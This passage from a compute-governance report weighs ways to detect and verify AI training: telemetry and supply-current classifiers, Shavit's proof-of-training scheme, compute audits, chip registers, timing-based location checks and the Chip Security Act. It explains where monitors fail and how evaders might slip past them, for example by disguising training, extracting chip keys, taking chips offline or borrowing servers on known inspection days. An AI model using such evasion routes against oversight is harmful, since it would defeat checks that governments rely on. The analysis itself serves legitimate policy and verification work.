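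The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no event after the comment period ended on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, still lists it as a proposal. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that the AI part of the rule was meant to carry out.

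Export law brought back customer checks in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. ChinaTalk puts this at about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that under the rule, suppliers should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and treat a failure to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already provide access above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

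The limit is low, since 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from China, and it gives the US government little notice of training runs. Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, but not how many chip-hours they use. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

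It also exempts chips that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses the next video. To apply the exemption properly, officials would need to know whether the chips are ranking videos or training a language model, which they can't learn from a list of customers.

### Recognising training from the chips' readings

Training takes more arithmetic per token than inference, so it uses more energy, and it produces different patterns of power, memory use and data traffic. Workload classification uses these signals to infer what a chip is doing. An earlier classifier that Ansari describes identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten network designs, but nobody was trying to evade detection. Two studies from 2026 included deliberately disguised training.

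Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips to detect training. Rahman works at MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, which would need this kind of monitoring. The two researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip, using about 117 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. Once a second they recorded nine quantities, including power, temperature and memory use. They then fitted a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that vote on each case, to some of the jobs and tested it on others.

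The forest correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second samples of readings. It identified 98.9% of the training and mislabelled 3.1% of the other work as training. When the researchers tested it on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, its average accuracy was 92%, but it found only 43% of the training that used the hardest kind.

An error rate of 3.1% can produce mostly false alarms where training is rare. Training made up over 60% of the jobs in the study. If a regulator watched 10,000 chips and only 100 were training, the classifier would correctly flag 99 chips and wrongly flag about 300, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false. A frontier run should be easier to recognise, because tens of thousands of chips would show the same pattern for weeks, giving the regulator time to gather more evidence. The extra evidence helps less if the errors have a common cause. If the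 classifier mislabels an unusual inference program on one chip, it will probably mislabel it on every chip that runs the program.

The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company can collect them from the chips it rents out without trusting the customer. A company that owns its chips would be reporting on itself, and Rahman and Tajdari say monitoring it would require hardware that protects the counters and signs each reading. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely.

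### Measuring the current from outside

A sensor on the power cable avoids some of this dependence on the owner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil of wire around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 to measure changes in the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded 62 runs, 23.4 hours in total, with a small language model of 168 million parameters.

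In this method, the operator first declares what the chip will do, which in this experiment was reading prompts, writing answers or standing idle. The software learns what the current looks like during those activities and flags anything else. It needs no examples of training, so an inspector doesn't have to guess in advance what undeclared training will look like.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson placed inside declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

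| | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Signal | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Current in the supply cable, about 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, at most eight chips together | One H200 |
| Sample | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| What the software decides | Whether the chip is training | Whether the work matches the declaration |
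| Training detected | 98.9% | At least 99.9% |
| False alarms | 3.1% of 30-second windows without training | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

### One false alarm, 30,000 sensors

If each chip in a cluster of 30,000 had a sensor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 3,400 false alarms an hour, or nearly one a second.

A single alarm is hardly enough to estimate a rate, however. If false alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 90 to 19,000 an hour across the cluster. The test also provides less evidence about busy chips than idle ones, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served a model for only 28 minutes. The alarm occurred while the chip was idle.

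| Rate assumed | False alarms per sensor per hour | Across 30,000 sensors, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One in 8.8 hours, as observed | 0.11 | 3,400 |
| Upper bound for an idle chip | 0.6 | 18,000 |
| Upper bound for a chip serving a model | 6.3 | 189,000 |

The last figure is high because the test was short, and the true rate could be far lower. But even 90 false alarms an hour would be more than 2,000 a day.

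Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when, say, a thousand chips raise the alarm together for ten minutes, which independent errors would almost never cause. A software update is a bigger problem, because it could change the current on all 30,000 chips at once. In one of Kimpson's tests, software that learned from about four minutes of answer-writing on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Using recordings from several days reduced this to below 1%.

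Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare, which may not be training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. A run that discarded every change to the model looked just like one that kept them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation.

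A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken. With one faulty set of reference recordings, the software missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the reference recordings are made, and regularly run known training jobs to check that the monitor detects them. They could not safely rely on a ready-made classifier. Kimpson tried two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published earlier in 2026. One labelled all the ordinary prompt-reading as training, and the other missed an entire training run.

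### Checking a declared run

Electrical signals may show that chips are training, but not which model they are training or how much compute it has taken in total. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed a way for a developer to prove these details to an inspector who doesn't trust it. The title refers to DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The scheme works as follows:

1. During training, built-in software on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It stores only a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the parameters. A change to the parameters changes the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the parameters.
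2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training program, the data in the order the model read it, and saved states of the model from regular points along the way.
3. An inspector selects chips at random and reads their stored codes.
4. For each code, the developer has to show where in a declared transcript the model had those parameters. If no transcript produces the code, the chip has taken part in a run that the developer hasn't accounted for.
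5. The inspector tests the transcript by loading one saved state into trusted computers, repeating the next stretch of training and comparing the result with the next saved state.
6. Once the transcript holds up, the inspector can count the run's FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of data.

Random selection keeps the number of inspections small. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and 29,000 of them were used in an undeclared run. If each of those chips holds at least one code from the run, an inspector who examines 100 chips chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding such a code.

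Repeating a small sample of the training also takes relatively little compute. If the transcript divides a 10^26 FLOP run into 1,000 segments, repeating 20 of them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or two days on the original cluster. If a tenth of the segments were false, the inspector would have an 88% chance of picking at least one false segment.

In the fifth step, the inspector has to allow for small differences when comparing results. Chips round their results, and large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs of the same program can end in slightly different states even if nobody has cheated. Allowing too large a difference weakens the proof. The recalculation also uses the developer's training data and saved models, which are among its most valuable secrets, so it would have to take place somewhere both sides trust.

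Shavit's scheme depends on chips that can take the snapshots and on a reliable register of where those chips are. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms. Governments could use Shavit's scheme to confirm a developer's report or to discover a run that is under way or finished, but not to learn about a run before it starts.

### Auditing how a company divides its GPU-hours

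*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies use less of their compute to make AI more capable. Outsiders could confirm that a company had done so through an audit, much like the financial audits of large companies, in which auditors work from the inside with access to company records.

Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the GPU-hours it took, who started it, when it ran and on what type of chip. For research jobs, the log would also link to the code and data. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human review. A job that helps both capability and safety would count as capability work.

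In one example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer use that later feeds into training, and 4% to software that monitors for misuse. The remaining 7% is idle. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capability. These projects would be chosen at random, with probability proportional to their compute, and an outside auditor would then verify the whole disclosure.

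The 30 descriptions would be good at exposing widespread mislabelling but would often miss rare cases. If 10% of the compute in that class belonged elsewhere, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one wrongly classed project, though somebody would still have to recognise it. If only 1% belonged elsewhere, the chance would be 26%.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that an audit with extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, but the system is only a proposal and the figure doesn't come from a trial.

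If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, it is small enough to check the change they have in mind, a fall in capability work from 66% to 20%. But it is large compared with a single training run. By the estimate quoted earlier, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and 6% of those is 30,000, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days. An audit could therefore be accurate about a company's overall effort and still miss a frontier model.

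Its main advantage is that it applies to developers that own their clusters, which customer checks don't cover. It also includes the experiments and internal use that a training total leaves out. A hundred-day run would span about seven disclosures, so a government would probably learn of it within weeks of the start, provided the company had labelled it correctly.

### From eight chips to 30,000

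Nobody has published a test of any method for recognising or measuring training on a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used groups of up to eight chips, and Kimpson used a single chip. Kimpson and two co-authors have studied how to detect training from a whole data centre's power draw, but only in simulation.

Larger scale might make detection easier in some ways. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data in a regular rhythm, which gives a monitor more to look for. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several chips, better than their average for single chips. But a commercial cluster may serve dozens of models to millions of users, and Kimpson's method needs a recording of every kind of declared work. When the recordings left out prompt-reading, the software flagged all prompt-reading. Training spread over many sites is also harder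 for any one observer to see.

Protecting companies' secrets limits what inspectors can learn. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings include no code, data or parameters, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip. More detailed measurements can slow it a great deal. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time, enough to stretch a hundred-day run to more than three and a half years.

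Signals that seem harmless can also reveal sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2022 study by Maia and colleagues, in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network it was running. An inspector who installs current sensors to detect training might therefore learn commercial secrets, and so might anyone who steals the recordings. Dean and Larsen's auditor would need to see much more, including records of research code and many conversations with the models. If the company has agreed not to keep a customer's data, the log would omit that customer's conversations, and the auditor would have less to check.

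### A trial that would settle feasibility

A convincing trial would need a working cluster of at least 10,000 chips and about three months. The company would continue its usual mix of training, experiments and serving customers. An independent referee would hold the true job records and schedule some extra training without telling the monitoring team. The team would see only the signals a regulator could expect to get, and each week it would identify which chips were training and estimate how much compute each run had used.

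Everyone would have to agree beforehand on what counts as success. A reasonable standard might be to find every run above 10^24 FLOP within a week, estimate its total within 30%, and raise no more than one false alarm a day across 30,000 chips. The false-alarm limit determines the size of the trial, because showing with 95% confidence that it was met would take about 2.2 million sensor-hours of declared work without a false alarm. Ten thousand sensors would collect that in nine days, but a single sensor like Kimpson's would take nearly 250 years. The trial should still last for months so that it includes software updates and new models.

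The company should repeat the trial with a team that tries to defeat the monitors and reports its methods only to the referee. A separate group could try to extract trade secrets from the recordings, to find out how much confidential information the monitoring exposes.

The trial should also compare readings that the chip's owner supplies with readings from sensors that the inspectors control. If only the owner's readings were good enough, governments could rely on workload classification in rented clusters, where the provider can collect the readings, but would need protected hardware or audits for companies that own their chips. If the inspectors' sensors were also good enough, governments could monitor both kinds of cluster, provided they had a legal right to install the sensors.

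## Whether tracking chips shows who can train a capable model

Sensors and audits work only at sites that inspectors know about. A government that tracked AI chips from the factory to the buyer could find sites before anyone trained a model there. It would have to count the chips as they leave the factory, record who owns them, and check from time to time that they are still where the owner says they are.

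### From lithography machine to data centre

To make an AI chip, a lithography machine first uses light to print a pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. The processor also needs very fast memory, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then joins the processor and several stacks of memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, at a scale no rival can match.

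Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Server makers such as Super Micro mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies, AI developers and resellers. The number of companies handling the chips grows at every step after packaging, which makes the chips harder to count.

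| Stage | Leading firms | What a government could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | Machines and where they are | How many chips each machine produces |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with almost all advanced chips | Wafers for each design | How many chips fail testing |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks sold | Which chips the stacks go into |
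| Packaging | TSMC | Finished AI chips | Who ends up with them |
| Design and sale | Nvidia | Chips sold to each customer | Resale |
| Servers | Super Micro and others | Chips in each server | Resale and swapped labels |
| Data centre | Many owners | Installed chips | Undeclared sites |

Packaging is probably the best place to count chips, because they are nearly finished and there are few plants to watch. Regulators could check the count against memory sales. Each H100 uses five stacks of memory, so if memory makers reported selling 5 million stacks for H100s and packaging plants reported 950,000 finished chips, 250,000 stacks would be unaccounted for. Many might be spares or rejects, but they would be enough for 50,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

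American export law already requires these plants to check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies, and the Commerce Department tightened the controls on both in November 2026. The checks are meant to keep advanced chips from restricted buyers, but because a plant has to know whose chips it is making, it also has most of the records it would need to count them.

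### A register of owners

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, and seven include a register of chip locations. The packaging plant could enter each chip in the register, and at each later sale the seller would record the transfer and the buyer would confirm it. Owners would also have to hand in scrapped chips, because otherwise a smuggler could pass off a missing chip as a broken one. Officials could then count all the chips owned by a parent company and its subsidiaries.

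The hardware formula from the first section gives the amount of training compute that such a stock of chips can supply. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a hundred days.

| Holding | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s (the limit in the November 2026 export rule) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 2,900 H100s | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
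| 29,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| 500,000 H100s (about what OpenAI had in early 2025, if all its chips were H100s) | 1.7 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

A company can make up for a small cluster by training for longer. With 2,900 chips, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in under three years, although better algorithms would probably make the model obsolete before it was finished.

A register also needs a common unit for different chips. American export rules use "total processing performance", which is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An H100 scores about 15,800. The unit measures only speed, and a company can't use all its chips efficiently for one model if they are in several cities or lack fast connections. The capacities in the table are therefore upper limits.

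A register would be most useful for warning officials about newcomers. If a company went from 2,000 chips to 30,000 in six months, officials could ask about its plans before it trained anything. They would learn much less about OpenAI, which already had enough chips in early 2025 for about 17 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. It is already well known that OpenAI could train a frontier model, and the register wouldn't show when it would start.

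Even without a register, outsiders can trace most chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 1% of these chips. Locations are much harder to find. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

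### Timing a reply

Location verification could show whether a chip is still at its registered location. In the timing-based version, a landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, whatever route the signal took. If the signal went through glass fibre all the way, the limit drops to about 1,000 km, because light is about a third slower in fibre.

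An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast enough reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. The test can't prove that a chip is far away, because a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy or the cable followed an indirect route.

How useful this is depends on how far the landmark is from the places it needs to rule out. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came in under a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for the equipment to process it. Several landmarks around a site would narrow the area where the chip could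 be, since it has to be within range of all of them.

A smuggler couldn't hide a chip in China by placing a computer near the landmark to forward messages, because the random number would still have to travel to the chip and back. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could use it to sign replies while the chip was used elsewhere.

The easiest way to avoid the test is to keep a chip off the internet. With a register, officials would know which chip had stopped responding and could ask its owner why. Even a perfect reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, and the person using it may be on another continent.

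### How well smugglers hide chips

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of them co-founded Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). At the 2025 price given earlier, each billion dollars would buy roughly 32,000 H100s, slightly more than a 10^26 FLOP training run needs.

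The alleged methods would have defeated an inspection that only counted servers and read their labels. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the defendants placed dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. A timed check that required each server to sign a random number with its chip's key would have exposed the dummies, because they couldn't produce the signature.

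Days later, prosecutors announced a second case, over a plan to send China what the newspaper describes as 600 chips worth $170 million. That would be $283,000 a chip, about nine times the price of an H100. The total fits 600 eight-chip servers much better, and if that is what they were, the case involved nearly 5,000 chips.

Trade records offer another way to estimate smuggling, since prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators discover. The nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of restricted or high-end Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At H100 prices, that is only about 430 chips. This figure is a minimum because smugglers have an incentive to keep shipments out of these records or mislabel them.

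C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion to China. That could be almost 150,000 H100s, but the figure measures purchases, not smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". Such a count can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended the company's contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 50,000 H100s.

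Epoch AI counts 3.36 million chips without a known owner, which is a rough maximum for the number smuggled. Many of these chips must belong to ordinary small companies, and some smuggled chips may instead be among the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. Estimates range from hundreds of chips to millions, and a register might be most useful for narrowing that range.

### What export rules reveal about buyers

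A company that applies for a licence to export chips has to tell the government who is buying them and where they are going. The government therefore learns more when it requires licences for exports to more countries.

The broadest attempt was the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and a programme for approved data centres. It would have given the Commerce Department something close to a list of all large foreign buyers. Exporters were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The department announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

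The remaining system covered fewer buyers. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences to ship chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese firms added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. American companies can ship chips to their own sites in these five countries without a licence but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the reports list the chips, Commerce will have a running count of the chips American firms hold there.

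The rule also applies after chips are delivered. According to the National Law Review, a foreign data centre that installed its chips years ago needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company. Jones Day points out that a licence is also necessary when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, so the company cannot avoid the rule by having someone else do the training. Malaysia plans to collect its own information by requiring data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

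Some information about chips comes from rules meant to limit their sale. In January 2026 the US government set conditions for selling chips of the H200 class to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register, a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to American customers, so applying the limit requires counting both. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

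None of these rules requires a report when a company buys chips for a data centre in the United States. A start-up could install 30,000 chips in Texas without appearing in any export record, even though a register would be most useful for tracking newcomers like this.

### The Chip Security Act and its companions

The Chip Security Act would require tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The committee text of July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four kinds of mechanism:

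- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular certification by an American company that it still controls all the chips;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can show a chip's location with significant confidence.

Commerce would choose among them, so the act could rely on paperwork. The July 2025 text also says nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a remote off-switch or a tracking device built into the hardware. The act covers only chips marketed for AI data centres.

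In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, compares the bill's original wording with later wording. The bill's deadlines became longer between the first version and the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
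| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Must do so within two years of the assessment | May do so within two years of the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, it would allow basic tracking to start as late as December 2027 and stronger mechanisms to arrive as late as the end of 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. A June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the first assessment begin on the day it became law.

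Rehman also objects that the act calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. An owner who knows the inspection date can borrow servers for the day. The reporting duty is better designed because it applies whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. So a chip that stops responding would lead to a report, after some time for repairs.

The March version allows Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip but doesn't require it to, and Rehman thinks it should. The record would be the closest thing in American law to a chip register. Without it, each company would know about its own chips, but nobody could add up how many one buyer holds.

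Congress has been considering the act together with two other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as first introduced, would also have made Commerce notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences. Legislators would then have known about individual large sales in advance.

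The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) deals with the start of the supply chain. Under the act, the United States would first negotiate with its allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China and then impose controls on foreign companies such as ASML. An early version would have stopped those companies from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission. This may preserve some information, since an engineer who visits a factory can see which machines are running.

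In December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. It has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, though the White House could still seek changes. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House separately. It would let Commerce require licences for renting computing power, and the applications would name the chips' users as well as their owners.

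### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

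Foster wants his bill to pass, so his recollection is not strong evidence by itself, but Nvidia's actions support him. The company already sells a service called Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as a small program that customers install on their servers. The program sends Nvidia readings from the chips, an inventory, and the results of checks that nobody has altered the chips' built-in software. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has used such readings and network delays to estimate where its chips are.

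Nvidia's monitoring software was optional for customers at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. In December 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. Over 100,000 chips run the software so far, about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide total.

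Foster and the industry association may have been talking about different things. Nvidia can evidently locate the chips of a customer who cooperates. It has not shown that it can locate chips whose owner controls the server and is trying to deceive it, or that the method would work for millions of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate worry, that adding location checks to chips would give hackers new ways to attack them. Site inspections avoid this problem but are slower and easier to fool.

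Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. Smugglers could no longer escape detection by letting a chip stop reporting, because a chip without a licence would be of little use. But the licensing system would amount to the off-switch that the July 2025 text avoided, and anyone who broke into it might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

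### Chips that a register would miss

Even an accurate register lists the owners of chips, who are often not the ones training models on them. The large data centres in Johor would appear under the names of the companies that own the servers, not their Chinese tenants. A developer could also rent 5,000 chips from each of six companies. If it could link the sites well, it would have enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days, and none of the six holdings would look unusual. Officials would need the providers' customer records to detect this.

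Tracking would also miss most existing chips at first. The Chip Security Act applies to chips exported after its deadline, and it may be impossible to add secure location checks to older ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years. But they would be as powerful as they are now, and if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips would by then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today.

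China's own production is the hardest gap to close. Chinese factories make AI chips that Huawei designs, and no American law can put those chips on a register. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't make frontier AI chips at present, because it would be too large and complex to hide. But even if its factories are in plain view, China could refuse to say where the chips go. Inspectors could count them only if China joined an agreement such as the draft treaty described earlier.

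Without one, other governments would have to search for the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could pass the European threshold in a month and reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. They conclude that tracking new chips can keep working as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, but that finding hidden chips will become impossible.

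### Testing the register

A government could test the idea by asking the packaging plants how many AI chips they made in one year and then trying to find them all. It would need to find nearly all of them, because a frontier cluster of 29,000 chips is only 0.14% of the world's 20.2 million. A register that listed 99% of the world's chips could still miss enough for seven such clusters. Missing chips would matter less if they were scattered among thousands of small owners, and inspectors could trace a sample to find out whether they were.

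Random checks on exported chips would show how much smuggling there is. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random and found every one in its proper place, they could be 95% confident that smugglers had diverted less than 1%. But if a country had exported 3 million chips, smugglers could still have diverted almost 30,000.

Location verification needs to be tested against people trying to cheat. A referee could secretly move 59 chips from a large group to another country and let a skilled team try to disguise the move. If the system caught all 59, the referee could again be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of chips moved and disguised in the same way. The referee should also record how often the system flagged chips that had not moved.

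The best test of early notice would use existing models. For each of the last 20 or so frontier models, researchers with access to sales and rental records could list every company that controlled enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP six months before training began. If the lists contained a few dozen names and nearly always included the developer, a register would be a good way to decide whom to ask. DeepSeek would be a hard case. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, or about 2,000 chips for two months, so officials looking for clusters of 29,000 chips would have missed it unless it owned many more than it used for V3.
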